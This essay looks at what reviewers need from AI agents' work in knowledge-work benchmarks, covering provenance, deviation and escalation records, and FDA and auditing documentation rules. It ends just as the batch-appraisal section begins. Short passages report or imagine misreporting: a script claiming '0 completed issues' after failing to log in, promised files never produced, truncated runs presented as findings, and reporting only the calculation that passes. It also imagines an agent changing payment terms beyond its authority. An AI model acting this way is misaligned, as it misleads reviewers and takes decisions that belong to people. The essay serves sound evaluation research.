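# What a Reviewer Needs to See in Work Done by AI: Auditable Work Products in Knowledge-Work Evaluation

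## Scores, work products and the reviewer's task

Knowledge work is labour that uses knowledge as its material and produces knowledge as its result, such as a tax computation, a compliance memo or a repaired program. A knowledge-work benchmark is a fixed set of office, legal, financial, clinical or engineering tasks on which developers and independent testers score AI systems. Each task includes instructions, a method for scoring the system's output, and usually files or software to work in. Companies publish the scores, and readers take them as evidence of how much knowledge work AI can do.

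Earlier tests of language models mostly measured single abilities, such as answering a question about a passage. A short answer that matches the reference answer is good evidence of such an ability. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, argue that work is different because somebody else has to inspect the result or build on it. For example, a manager may have to sign a memo, or another engineer may have to maintain a program. A result can be correct but hard for these people to check, and a score may measure only correctness.

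### What an agent leaves behind

Most of these benchmarks now test agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a file system, a browser or a database. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for software engineering. The model receives the task and a description of its tools. It then works in a loop, issuing a command and reading the result. It can use a terminal, read and write files, and send requests to the business applications in the test environment, including an online shop, a customer database and a ticketing system. The loop ends when the model outputs a "task complete" marker, or after one hour.

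Once the agent has finished, the reviewer may have an answer or a document to look at. There may also be new files, and changed database records that no document mentions. The model usually describes what it did in a final message. The trajectory is the log of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, and the final state is the condition of the files, databases and services after the agent has finished.

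The *work output* is only the visible content, such as an answer, a paragraph or a table. The *work product* is everything the task leaves for the next person or system: the visible content, any changed files or records, and the information needed to check and use them.

The pieces can conflict. In one APEX-SWE task, the model GPT-5.1 Codex had to look up completed issues in a project-management tool, build a report and upload it. Instead of using the tool that would have logged it in automatically, it wrote its own requests, which the service rejected. The model spent more than 60% of an 83-turn run trying to get past those rejections. Its final script reported "0 completed issues". Someone who saw only that line would conclude that the project had no completed issues, but the trajectory shows that the script never logged in. The task's tests caught the failure, but an office has no such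 tests. The trajectory is also a poor substitute for a proper record, since runs on tasks of this type averaged more than fifty turns.

### How a product becomes a score

A grader is whatever turns a work product into a score. The simplest grader compares a final answer with a key. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the data company Databricks, uses this kind of grader. Its 133 questions cover nearly a century of US Treasury Bulletins, about 89,000 pages of prose and tables, and each question has one correct answer that a program can check. The agent has to find the right pages, extract the right figures and calculate the answer. In March 2026, agents built on what were then the newest models averaged 34.1% with access to the whole archive.

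A second kind of grader is test code, which runs after the agent stops and inspects the final state. APEX-SWE has 200 tasks graded this way. Half require a working connection between several services, and the tests query those services directly. The other half require the agent to repair a fault in existing software, after which the tests that failed before must pass and the rest must still pass. One agent wrote a script that found low-stock products and emailed an alert. The alert listed three products instead of six, so the script passed only five of seven tests and the agent failed the task. The best model in March 2026 passed 40.5% of tasks, averaged over three attempts at each.

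A slide deck or a legal memo has no answer key, and test code can check little of what matters in it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) relied on expert comparison instead. The OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built from their own work. For the 220 public tasks, experts in the same occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. When experts preferred the human deliverable, the most common reason they gave was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. Some models' final messages included a promise of a file that was never produced.

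In the first GDPval results, from September 2025, experts rated 47.6% of the deliverables from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's. A later update put the top model at roughly 74%. OpenAI gave no GDPval figure for its more recent GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes report of October 2026. The main source for current models is the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm that runs the same tasks. In late November 2026 its leaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The three are tied, since the margins of error are about 26 points either way.

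Those points are Elo ratings, the system chess players use, which the firm computes from blind comparisons between pairs of deliverables. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, a model rated 266 points higher would win about 82% of comparisons against it, and a ten-point lead over any model means winning about 51%. The ratings rank models against one another, not against human professionals, so they cannot be compared with the 47.6%. In an earlier version of the ranking, the judge was an AI model. Older ratings cannot be compared with current ones, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had re-anchored the scale by early September. The order also depends on the tasks. On AA-Briefcase, its private set of longer office projects, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, ahead of Opus 5.5.

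AI can also score much lower when its work is compared with a paid professional's. The Remote Labor Index covers freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and its human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in mid-2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met this standard on 15.8% of projects. The best agent at the index's launch met it on 2.5%.

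The remaining common grader is a rubric, a list of written criteria that a person or a model judges met or unmet. Criteria often carry different weights. For one set of legal tasks, Artificial Analysis has a panel of three judges check each deliverable against every criterion. A deliverable that contains a material fabrication, meaning something the source documents do not support, scores zero even if it meets every criterion. The research institute Epoch AI wrote rubrics for its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models reached the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

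### Checking the work and checking the claim

People use the word "audit" for two jobs. One is checking the work, which means judging whether a single product is right and fit to use. For this, the reviewer needs the task, the sources and the product. The other is checking the claim, which means judging whether a score supports what somebody has said about the system. For this, the reviewer needs the test code or the rubric, a description of the tasks, and the sentence in the announcement or news story that makes the claim.

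Either check can fail while the other succeeds. Epoch's 65% may be an accurate count of criteria met, but it would be wrong to say that the models did 65% of the work acceptably. Hong and colleagues add that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have earned their points on the easier criteria. Conversely, a modest claim about an average score can be sound even if some of the products behind it are badly wrong.

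People can also overclaim, less obviously, by applying a score to work that the benchmark never included. Patwardhan and colleagues state that their GDPval tasks are one-shot, supply the full context in the prompt, and leave out work that depends on communication between people. A high GDPval score is therefore weak evidence on whether a system would stop and consult a colleague. Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark designers record the required work product separately from the part the score covers. They found that the score covered less than the full product in all three benchmarks they examined: OfficeQA Pro, APEX-SWE and GDPval.

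A colleague verifying a work product and a grader scoring it rely on much of the same material. If the product contains no sources, the colleague cannot verify it and the grader cannot give credit for sound sourcing.

### A correct figure without a source

Hua and colleagues use as a case an OfficeQA Pro question about US spending on national defense. The agent must combine monthly figures reported in 1953 and in 1940 and adjust them for inflation using a consumer price index that is not in the archive. The agent could return the correct number and nothing else.

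An examiner with the answer key can immediately mark this figure correct, but a reviewer in a finance department has no key, because the department would not have set the task if it had known the answer. To check the figure, the reviewer has to repeat the whole job by finding the right tables in the archive, adding up the months, picking the index value and doing the calculation. If the two results match, the department has paid for the same work twice. If they differ, the reviewer still cannot tell which is wrong. Both may be right, because the Treasury often revised its published statistics in later issues and the two calculations may use different versions.

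With a few extra lines giving the issue and table behind each figure, the monthly totals, the index value and the formula, the reviewer could check the result by looking up a handful of entries and repeating one calculation.

### What the reviewer looks for

Those extra lines supply source support and provenance, two of the things that make a product checkable. *Source support* means that the cited material contains what the product attributes to it. If a memo cites a particular Bulletin for a spending total, for example, that Bulletin gives that total for that period. *Provenance* is the recorded path from a value or statement back to its origin, including the version used and each change made along the way. For example, a note beside a spreadsheet cell might give the issue and table, and state that the figure is the revised one, converted from thousands to millions. A product can have provenance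 without source support, as when a citation leads to an exact page that doesn't support the claim, or source support without provenance, as when a claim matches a source that nobody recorded.

*Acceptance criteria* are conditions, stated in advance, that a product must meet to be accepted. In an APEX-SWE task about welcome emails, one criterion was that the subject and body match a set template. A script sent seven emails but failed this criterion. Without such criteria, the reviewer has to guess what "done" meant and can easily approve whatever arrived.

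A reviewer needs to know where the work did not go to plan. A *deviation record* notes each departure from the prescribed procedure, with its reason and effect. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the limit on the length of the tested models' responses so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The missing record might have read: "22% of runs hit the length limit; treat them as missing data." An *escalation record* notes what the agent or worker referred to someone with more authority or knowledge, when, why and with what result. The agent locked out of the project-management tool could have written a one-sentence record: "Login refused; asked the administrator for access at 14:10; no reply yet, so the count of completed issues is unknown."

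The *handoff state* is what the receiver needs to know to continue: what is done, checked, unfinished or blocked, and who acts next. For a small job, this is a complete handoff: "The upload script works in the test environment, nobody has deployed it, and the operations lead must approve the credentials first."

How much each of these things matters depends on the *work activity*, a kind of work that is larger than a task, smaller than a job and found in many occupations. In record-keeping, the product is an official record that others will rely on for years, so provenance matters most, including which fields changed. In procedure execution, the worker carries out prescribed steps, so a reviewer wants to see that the mandatory steps were completed and what the worker did when one could not be. An appraisal, such as a claims review or a property valuation, ends in a judgment. According to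 Hua and colleagues' list, the product of an appraisal has to show the standard applied, the evidence inspected and a justification that a second assessor can verify.

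## The theory: deriving requirements from studies of work and of testing

Hua and colleagues try to base the list of things that make a product checkable on more than good office habits. They take premises from sociology, organisation studies and the theory of testing, and derive from them four fields that a benchmark report should fill in. The *represented activity* is the kind of work the tasks stand for. The *tested setting* is the materials, tools, role and stage of work that the benchmark gives the system. The *required work product* is what the activity should leave behind in that setting, and the *evaluated result* is the part of that product the grader looks at.

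The first version of their paper, from May 2026, had three steps and combined the last two fields. The revised version, which appeared by November, separates them so that a reader can compare what the work required with what the grader checked.

### Activity and setting

Hua and colleagues base their account of the represented activity on the sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988), which describes how roles, authority and areas of responsibility organise expert work. They infer that similar text can be different kinds of work. For example, "The contract has no termination clause" might be a paralegal's note, a lawyer's advice to a client or an auditor's finding, and each writer is responsible for it in a different way. The sentence alone doesn't show which job the writer was doing, so the benchmark's designers have to specify it.

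The usual labels rarely do this. "Healthcare" and "legal" each cover many activities, and a benchmark may sample only a few of them. "Retrieval" and "summarisation" are too narrow. Finding the right documents is part of an investigation, but an investigator also has to choose among them and reconstruct what happened.

The requirement concerning the tested setting comes from two studies of how people get things done. Hua and colleagues read Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) as arguing that people act through the materials, tools, instructions and social circumstances at hand, which an abstract description of the task leaves out. Edwin Hutchins, in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), treats thinking as spread across people, artefacts and surroundings. If they are right, a good performance is partly due to the setting. For example, if an agent is given the three relevant documents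 and writes a sound memo, that is little evidence that it could have found them among three thousand.

A report should state whether the materials included outdated or conflicting versions, which tools the system had, what it could decide and what it had to escalate, and whether it was drafting, reviewing or filing. These conditions limit what a result is evidence for. For example, SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks built from real problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, and each task sets the problem report, the state of the code and the tests in advance. A high score is evidence that the agent can write a patch that passes those tests, but weak evidence that it can clarify what users want or plan how to undo a change that goes wrong.

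### What the receiver needs

The argument depends mostly on the required work product, because that is where provenance, deviation records and handoff states all come in. One of its main premises comes from Star and Griesemer's (1989) *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to show how changing environments drive evolution, so he needed specimens tied to exact places and times. He depended on amateur naturalists and backwoods trappers to supply many of them. Annie Alexander, who founded and paid for the museum, complained in a letter that two skulls from a trapper had arrived broken. Trappers killed animals with a blow to the head, and most cared only about what a skin would sell for.

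Grinnell dealt with the problem by having collectors follow standard methods. They recorded the habitat and time of capture in a notebook with a fixed format, and did not have to know any evolutionary theory or agree with Grinnell about what the animals were for. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that without a label, "a specimen is just dead meat". Star and Griesemer call the specimens, field notes and maps *boundary objects*, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all the groups to recognise as the same thing.

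The spending figure that an agent returns without naming a Bulletin or a table is in the position of the unlabelled specimen.

The museum's experience also suggests keeping requirements easy to follow. Star and Griesemer point out that Grinnell could not make his directions so complicated that they interfered with camping, trapping and bargaining with farmers. His methods were exacting, and later museum workers have found them overly fastidious, but they were simple enough for amateurs to learn. By analogy, a benchmark can require detailed records from an agent if the rules for making them are clear and don't interfere with the work itself. Not every shared document is a boundary object, however. A later article on the concept, *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l'origine d'un concept*, warned that people had focused on the flexibility of boundary objects and neglected the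 working arrangements around them.

Organisation theory has a more general version of the same premise. Malone and Crowston, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994), define coordination as managing the dependencies between activities. They find that several dependencies commonly arise when one activity produces something that another uses. The producer usually has to finish before the consumer can start, so someone has to tell the consumer that the product is ready. The product also has to reach the consumer, who has to be able to use it. People make it usable by standardising it, asking the users what they need, or involving them in the design.

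These fit the parts of a work product fairly well. From a handoff note, the next person learns what is ready and what is not. Setting acceptance criteria is a way to ask users what they need before the work begins. Source support and provenance make a figure usable for someone who has to vouch for it.

How much a work product must contain depends on how much its maker and its reader differ in knowledge and interests. Carlile (2004), in *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming*, describes three kinds of boundary between groups with different knowledge. At a *syntactic* boundary, the groups share a vocabulary, and information only has to be transferred. At a *semantic* boundary, they interpret the same words differently, so someone has to translate. At a *pragmatic* boundary, they also have different interests, and the knowledge itself has to change before both can use it. An analyst's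 table might need only a source column if it goes to another analyst, but it would need an explanation of "obligations" and "outlays" if it goes to a journalist. This work doesn't provide a single template for a checkable product, and a benchmark that requires a handoff has to specify who receives the product.

Hua and colleagues base the evaluated result on a simpler principle, taken from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two theorists of educational testing, that a score is evidence for what the test checked. Anyone who draws a broader conclusion from the score has to justify it. If a grader looks only at a rewritten paragraph, for example, the score shows that the system can rewrite a paragraph, but not whether it kept the citations intact or corrected an outdated claim elsewhere in the document.

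None of these steps is a strict deduction. For example, Abbott's account shows that roles matter to expert work, but concluding that a benchmark report needs a field for them requires a further judgment. Hua and colleagues present the fields as a minimum for reporting. The fields omit task sampling, grader reliability and much else that affects a benchmark's quality.

### The four fields filled in

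Suppose a benchmark task has an agent work as an accounts clerk at a hospital. A supplier has sent a signed letter that gives a new address and asks for payment within 14 days instead of 30. The agent's instructions are to update the supplier register, enter the letter's reference number beside any change, and refer requests about payment terms to the finance manager. When the agent stops, test code checks that the address field contains the new address.

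| Field | Entry for the supplier task |
|---|---|
| Represented activity | Record-keeping: updating an official record |
| Tested setting | One letter, supplied with the task; write access to the register; a clerk's role, with no authority over payment terms; the filing stage |
| Required work product | The new address with the letter's reference number; payment terms left at 30 days; a message to the finance manager about the 14-day request |
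| Evaluated result | The content of the address field |

An agent that did everything right would pass, but so would one that entered the address, changed the payment terms on its own authority and told nobody. The score is evidence that the agent can copy an address from a letter into the right field of this register, but not that it can keep supplier records.

### Evaluation gaps and scope boundaries

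A critic could add requirements to the third row of that table indefinitely. To prevent this, Hua and colleagues classify each requirement by its source, which may be the task, the benchmark's own claim about what it measures, or the analyst's inference about what real work would need. When the grader does not check a property, the omission is an *evaluation gap* if the task or the claim requires that property, and a *scope boundary* if only the analyst's inference supports it.

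In the supplier task, the reference number and the message to the finance manager are evaluation gaps because the instructions required both. Suppose the benchmark's makers also advertise it as a test of "audit-ready records". An auditor would expect such records to include the old address and the date of the change. Omitting these from the tests would be an evaluation gap too, even though they aren't in the instructions, because the makers claimed to test for audit-ready records. An experienced accountant might add that someone should telephone the supplier, since fraudsters forge letters like this one. The phone call is a scope boundary because nobody asked the agent to make it or claimed to measure it. The hospital should not treat the score as evidence about fraud control, but this omission is not a fault in the test code.

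The rule is fair to benchmark designers, perhaps too fair. If they delete "audit-ready" from the advertisement, the missing history becomes a scope boundary instead of a gap, even though the test code hasn't changed. Their claim is now true, but a hospital that wants to know whether the agent keeps a proper history is no better informed. Buyers therefore have as much reason to read the list of scope boundaries as the list of gaps.

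A benchmark's claims can also be too vague for the rule to settle. OfficeQA Pro's makers present it as a test of "grounded reasoning", but its grader checks only the final answer. In the May version of their paper, Hua and colleagues called the lack of a scored memo or evidence table a gap. Under the later rule, whether it is a gap depends on what "grounded" means. A correct number may be enough if the answer has to depend on the archive, but if the agent has to show its grounds, the grader misses something the benchmark claims to measure. Requirements that come from a task's instructions are less open to dispute, and Hua and colleagues' audit of APEX-SWE's test code compares the tests with those instructions.

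### When the product is only evidence about its maker

Educational testers already had methods for connecting a score to a claim. The best known is evidence-centred design, which *On the structure of educational assessments* (Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond, 2003) presents as a framework for building new tests and analysing existing ones. The designer first decides what claim the test should support about the student, then what behaviour would be evidence for that claim, and only then writes tasks that bring out the behaviour.

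*Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005) uses a court case to explain how evidence supports a claim. A witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after someone stole one. The sighting supports the claim that the defendant is the thief through a *warrant*, a general rule that connects evidence to a claim. Here the warrant is that people who steal cars tend to drive them away. But a friend might have lent the defendant a different red car. A correct test answer is open to similar doubt, because a student or an AI model may have reached it without using the ability being tested.

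Mislevy and Riconscente also use the term "work products", but they value a product for what it shows about the person who made it. Their running example is a graduate course in which students analyse a real test of their choice and write a final essay about it. The instructor reads the essay to find out what the student has understood, and it has served its purpose once the student has a grade.

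An office keeps and uses the product, which changes what a grader should look for. If every agent in a benchmark enters the letter's reference number, a tester comparing the agents would drop that criterion because it no longer separates strong agents from weak ones, but the hospital's auditor still needs the number in every record. Conversely, a tester may want to see a student's rough working because it exposes a misunderstanding, while the next person in an office would rather not read it.

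AI benchmarks rank systems, but people also read them as samples of the work those systems would deliver. Hua and colleagues keep the testers' rule that the claim comes first, but they use studies of work to decide what the product should contain. A benchmark built only on the testers' principles could measure ability well and still ignore whether anyone could use the agent's work.

### Eighteen work activities

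A designer needs a vocabulary to fill in the field for the represented activity. Hua and colleagues built one from O\*NET, a US database that describes occupations through short statements of what workers do. They began with 18,796 task statements and kept the 12,611 that belong to occupations needing at least moderate preparation. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to help find statements mainly about physical labour, performance or routine clerical duties, and removed 147 of these, leaving 12,464.

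A stricter screen selected 8,372 statements for grouping. A model rewrote each one without its professional vocabulary, so that similar tasks could be grouped together even if one was a nurse's and the other an engineer's. Software then mapped the rewritten statements to points, with similar meanings close together, and a clustering algorithm found 108 dense groups. The authors merged and divided these by hand, using summaries from the model Claude Opus 4.7. They rejected their first three attempts, which produced 38, 39 and 16 activities. The fourth produced 19, which they reduced to 18 by merging a small cluster of clinical support tasks into procedure execution. The May version had credited an expert panel with this step. The authors then applied the 18 labels to all 12,464 statements. Record-keeping received 882, procedure execution 735 and appraisal 453, together about a sixth of the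 total. Because these are counts of statements, they are a poor guide to how many hours people spend on each activity.

The data did not fully determine these categories, and another team with the same statements could reasonably have ended up with 15 activities or 25. The algorithm classed more than half of the statements (4,487 of 8,372) as noise because they lay outside any dense group, and the authors had to assign them to the nearest clusters by degree of fit. When the authors regrouped the other statements with a different algorithm, the two groupings scored 0.46 on an index of agreement where 1 means identical and 0 is the level expected by chance.

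For a reporting vocabulary, it matters more whether people can use it. Two independent reviewers read 18 unlabelled cards, each with example tasks from one activity, and named the activities in their own words. By Hua and colleagues' coding, one reviewer recognised 15 of the activities outright and the other 16. After seeing the definitions, both matched all 18 correctly. That is encouraging, but the authors had picked the examples by hand, and real benchmark tasks will often be messier. In an earlier check, a language model placed 98.3% of 5,826 skills from ESCO, the European Union's catalogue of skills and occupations, among the 18 activities. Hua and colleagues treated that as a sign that the labels are legible, not as validation.

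The reviewers had the most trouble distinguishing procedure execution from record-keeping, because the two can overlap. When a nurse gives a drug and signs the chart, for example, the last step of the procedure is making a record. A designer who has to choose one label might ask for evidence of the chart entry but not of the dose, or the reverse. Hua and colleagues avoid this choice by letting a task represent several activities. They give both labels to an APEX-SWE task in which the agent writes a script to upload a file of user records, so the task would need the evidence required for each activity.

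### The case for scoring results alone

Someone who runs a benchmark could object that these requirements are expensive and unnecessary. A program can compare an answer with a key at almost no cost, and anyone who repeats the comparison gets the same score. GDPval's expert comparisons were slow, and the experts often disagreed. New criteria for provenance or handoff would require more such judgments. They might also reward agents for producing paperwork.

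A final-answer score is also valid for a narrow claim. If Databricks reports that agents answer about a third of its hard questions on Treasury Bulletins correctly, that can be true without any memo or evidence table. The score may also be evidence of broader ability, because a total that depends on many monthly figures is hard to guess. An agent that consistently gets such totals right has very probably been finding the right tables and adding up the figures properly, whether or not it shows its work. The same skills should help it with other documents, so the score might predict how well it does on work that looks nothing like the test. Studies in real workplaces would measure this more directly, but they are slow, costly and often private, and their results depend on training and management as well as on the AI.

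Hua and colleagues concede that closed questions make grading reproducible without experts, and that narrow tests make failures easier to diagnose. They accept that a benchmark may test one stage of the work with tidy materials, provided that its report includes this limitation. They object to broad claims based on the narrow score. Finding out whether the score predicts wider performance requires comparing several systems' scores with how well the same systems do the wider work. Some parts of the work look especially hard to predict this way. None of the Treasury questions includes an instruction that the agent lacks the authority to follow, so a correct total is poor evidence about whether the agent would refer the payment terms to the finance manager.

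If a score perfectly predicted that an agent would get 90% of such figures right, a manager could use it to decide how much checking to pay for, but a reviewer would still need the sources for any particular figure to check it.

This reply is stronger on what a reviewer needs than on what a benchmark should do about it. Nobody has yet tested whether filling in the four fields makes benchmarks better. A researcher could give two groups of readers the same results, one with the fields and one without, and see which group draws more conclusions that the scores cannot support. Another could track whether benchmark designers who write down the required product go on to build stricter graders. We also don't know how far the premises about human work apply to AI agents. Grinnell's curators could not go back and watch the animal being caught, but an AI agent that takes over from another agent may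 be able to read the whole trajectory in seconds, so it might need a shorter handoff note than a person would, or a different one.

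## Professional rules: records, procedures and appraisals compared

Hua and colleagues also wrote a short entry for each of their 18 work activities, listing what the finished product should contain. A record-keeping product should preserve the record's version and provenance, the change to each field, any constraints on how long to keep the record, and a way to find it again. A procedure-execution product should document the mandatory steps carried out, any deviations, escalation decisions, and the final status. An appraisal should give the standard applied, the evidence inspected, the judgment, and reasons that a second assessor can check.

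The revised paper words these entries differently from the May version but requires nearly the same things. The entries cite no outside authority. In the May version, Hua and colleagues suggested that future researchers compare their activities with professional standards. Some professions have enforced documentation rules for decades, and if the entries are sound, they should resemble those rules.

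Three sets of US rules cover similar topics. Drug manufacturers work under federal regulations, and the section on batch records dates from 1978. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects their plants and publishes guidance on how it interprets the regulations, including *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), which covers records. That document isn't binding, though many of the regulations it cites are.

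Property appraisers follow the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP), published by The Appraisal Foundation. State-licensed and state-certified appraisers must comply with the standards in federally related property transactions. States can impose broader requirements. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Section 1455.240 Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP)* requires all real estate appraisers the state licenses to follow the current 2024 edition.

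Auditors of public companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), including *AS 1215* on audit documentation. Amendments to two paragraphs of *AS 1215* take effect on 15 December 2026, but they change little more than the wording.

### A corrected thermometer certificate

Suppose a drug manufacturer keeps batch 118 of an injectable medicine in a cold room from 2 to 6 March. The temperature should not exceed 8.0 °C. At 08:00 and 16:00 each day, a technician records the raw reading from thermometer T-14. The plant then adds the +0.2 °C correction from the thermometer's calibration certificate. The highest raw reading, 7.6 °C at 16:00 on 4 March, becomes 7.8 °C, so the batch passes.

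On 9 March the calibration laboratory sends a corrected certificate. The original, dated 12 January, had a mistyped correction, and the right figure is +0.5 °C. This raises the raw reading of 7.6 °C to 8.1 °C, which is above the limit. The other eight recorded readings stay below 8.0 °C with the new correction. The log should contain ten readings for the batch, but the one for 08:00 on 5 March, right after the high reading, is missing.

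The plant gives an AI agent three jobs: updating the register of instruments (record-keeping), carrying out the written procedure for re-checking old readings (procedure execution), and drafting a judgment on whether the plant can release the batch (appraisal).

### Updating the register

The visible result of the first job is one changed number. An agent could replace +0.2 with +0.5 and do nothing else. A reviewer who opened the register a year later would see +0.5 there and +0.2 in the calculations for batch 118, with no explanation of the difference.

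A more useful entry might read:

> On 9 March at 14:05, the calibration agent changed the correction for T-14 from +0.2 °C to +0.5 °C. The new value comes from certificate C-201A of 9 March, which replaces C-201 because C-201 contained a typing error. It applies to all readings since 12 January. M. Ortiz checked the entry at 14:40. Both certificates are in the T-14 file.

This covers most of Hua and colleagues' entry for record-keeping. The certificate numbers give the version and provenance, the old value shows what changed, and the last sentence shows where to look. The starting date is easy to leave out, but if the register gave only the entry date, a reader could reasonably assume that the new correction applied from 9 March, and batch 118 would keep its pass.

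The FDA expects data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate (ALCOA). Hua and colleagues' "provenance" overlaps with some of these criteria, but their entry doesn't mention who made a change or when. The register records this information in its two names and two times.

Much of FDA's guidance is about the information needed to interpret a number. For example, the number 23 means nothing without a unit such as milligrams. This information can also include when a measurement was taken, by whom and with what instrument. A plant has to keep whatever someone would need to reconstruct the activity. If the plant had kept only the figure 7.8 °C for batch 118, without the raw reading or the correction behind it, nobody could have applied the new certificate.

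FDA's rules on copies reflect the same concern. Some laboratory instruments produce files that an analyst can reprocess, for example by moving the baseline of a chart so that the peaks look larger or smaller. A printout does not count as a true copy, because nobody can reprocess it and it may omit the part of the chart where a contaminant would appear. An agent that converts a spreadsheet of readings into a PDF may cause a similar loss, since the reviewer can no longer see the formulas.

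FDA also describes an *audit trail*, a secure, time-stamped record in which the computer system automatically logs each creation, change or deletion. The agent's own account is weaker evidence because it may be wrong. But an audit trail usually can't show why the laboratory changed its certificate, so a reviewer needs both the log and a written reason. FDA likewise expects a justification when an analyst reprocesses data.

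The value of the log depends on who can alter it. FDA recommends that administrators who can change a system's files and settings be independent of those responsible for the content. By that standard, the agent that edits the register should not also have administrator rights over it. It also should not work under a technician's login, because FDA objects to shared logins, which prevent a reviewer from telling which individual acted. The guidance is from 2018 and does not address AI agents, but giving the agent its own account and having a named person check its entries would at least separate the agent's actions from the technician's.

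A plant also can't let staff jot data on loose paper, copy it into the permanent record and throw the paper away. The nearest equivalent for an agent may be a temporary file of calculations that it deletes when it finishes.

The sample register entry lacks one part of Hua and colleagues' entry, retention. eCFR's *§ 211.180 General requirements*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, requires a plant to keep drug batch records for at least one year after the batch expires. An agent can't work out that date from the certificate. The register software could apply it automatically, in which case the agent only has to avoid deleting anything.

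### Re-checking the old readings

The plant's re-check procedure has five steps. The agent must list every batch that T-14 monitored since 12 January, recalculate each reading from the raw value, compare the results with the limit, report any problem to the quality unit, and put affected batches on hold. T-14 also monitored batch 117, which the plant shipped in February. The agent's record could look like this:

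> In step 1, I found batches 117 and 118. In step 2, I recalculated all 12 readings for batch 117 and 9 of 10 for batch 118. The deviation is that the log has no reading for 08:00 on 5 March, and I left it blank rather than estimate it. In step 3, I found that batch 117 peaked at 7.7 °C and batch 118 reached 8.1 °C at 16:00 on 4 March. In step 4, I reported the high reading and the gap to K. Lindqvist in the quality unit at 15:40 and have had no reply yet. In step 5, I put batch 118 on hold at 15:45. The re-check is incomplete, and the quality unit decides next.

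Each part of Hua and colleagues' entry for procedure execution appears here. A much shorter version, "Re-check complete, one reading above the limit", would hide the gap.

The drug regulations give a reviewer the prescribed procedure and the account of what happened in the same file. eCFR's *§ 211.186 Master production and control records* requires a plant to prepare a master record for the product before making a batch, to keep batches uniform. eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* then requires the record of each batch to begin with an accurate copy of the relevant master record. A benchmark could do the same by having the agent return the procedure with an entry under every step.

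The batch record must also include the dates, the major equipment, the batch of each ingredient, the weights, the test results, any sampling and any investigation. It must identify who performed each significant step and who supervised or checked it. If automated equipment performed the step, the record must identify who checked it. An AI agent that recalculates temperatures would plausibly count as automated equipment, in which case a log that named only the agent would not meet this requirement. Hua and colleagues' entry has no place to name the person who checked the step.

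Another required item is the yield, both as an amount and as a percentage of what the ingredients should theoretically produce. Suppose a plant should get 10,000 vials from a batch and sets the minimum at 95%, but gets 9,100. Something may have gone wrong even if somebody signed for every step. A count can also reveal a shortfall in the re-check. Two readings a day for five days makes ten, so a reviewer who sees "9 of 10" can tell that one is missing, which they couldn't learn from "Recalculated all available readings", even though it would be true.

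Ticks and initials are also poor evidence of work. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3* explains in a background discussion that an auditor should support completed and initialled steps with proper documentation in the working papers. In the re-check, that documentation would be the table of raw readings, corrections and results behind step 2.

Drug manufacturers must document their work as they do it. Section 211.100 of the regulations also requires them to record and justify any deviation from a written production procedure. The agent recorded that one reading is missing and that it did not estimate a replacement. The quality unit would still want to know why the reading is missing, which the agent may be unable to find out.

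Suppose the technician recalls that the display showed "about seven" that morning, and someone wants to fill the gap from memory. The PCAOB has a rule for a similar problem, when an auditor realises after closing the file that it may not show that some work was done. An oral explanation alone is not persuasive evidence, although it can clarify written evidence. Anything the auditor adds later must carry the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it. By the same reasoning, the technician's memory could go into the file as a dated note, but not into the empty cell of the temperature log.

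The drug rules are stricter than Hua and colleagues' entry about escalation, where the word "choices" leaves the worker to decide what to refer. Under eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, the quality unit must review and approve every production record before the plant releases a batch, whether or not the worker noticed a problem. An escalation note is still useful because it can stop people from using the batch before the review, which may come much later.

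The plant must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if it has already distributed the batch, and must record its conclusions and follow-up. The investigation must also cover other batches that may be connected with the problem, so batch 117 belongs in the re-check. An agent that looked only at batch 118 could record its work flawlessly and still leave the investigation incomplete.

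FDA also requires plants to keep results they would rather not use. A plant can exclude a test result from its decision on a batch if an investigation justifies it, but the quality unit must still see the original result and the investigation report. FDA prohibits *testing into compliance*, which means testing different samples until one passes. An AI agent could do much the same by running a calculation several ways and reporting only the version that keeps the batch below 8.0 °C. A reviewer would need to see the discarded runs to notice this, and Hua and colleagues' entry doesn't mention them unless they count as deviations.

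### Judging the batch

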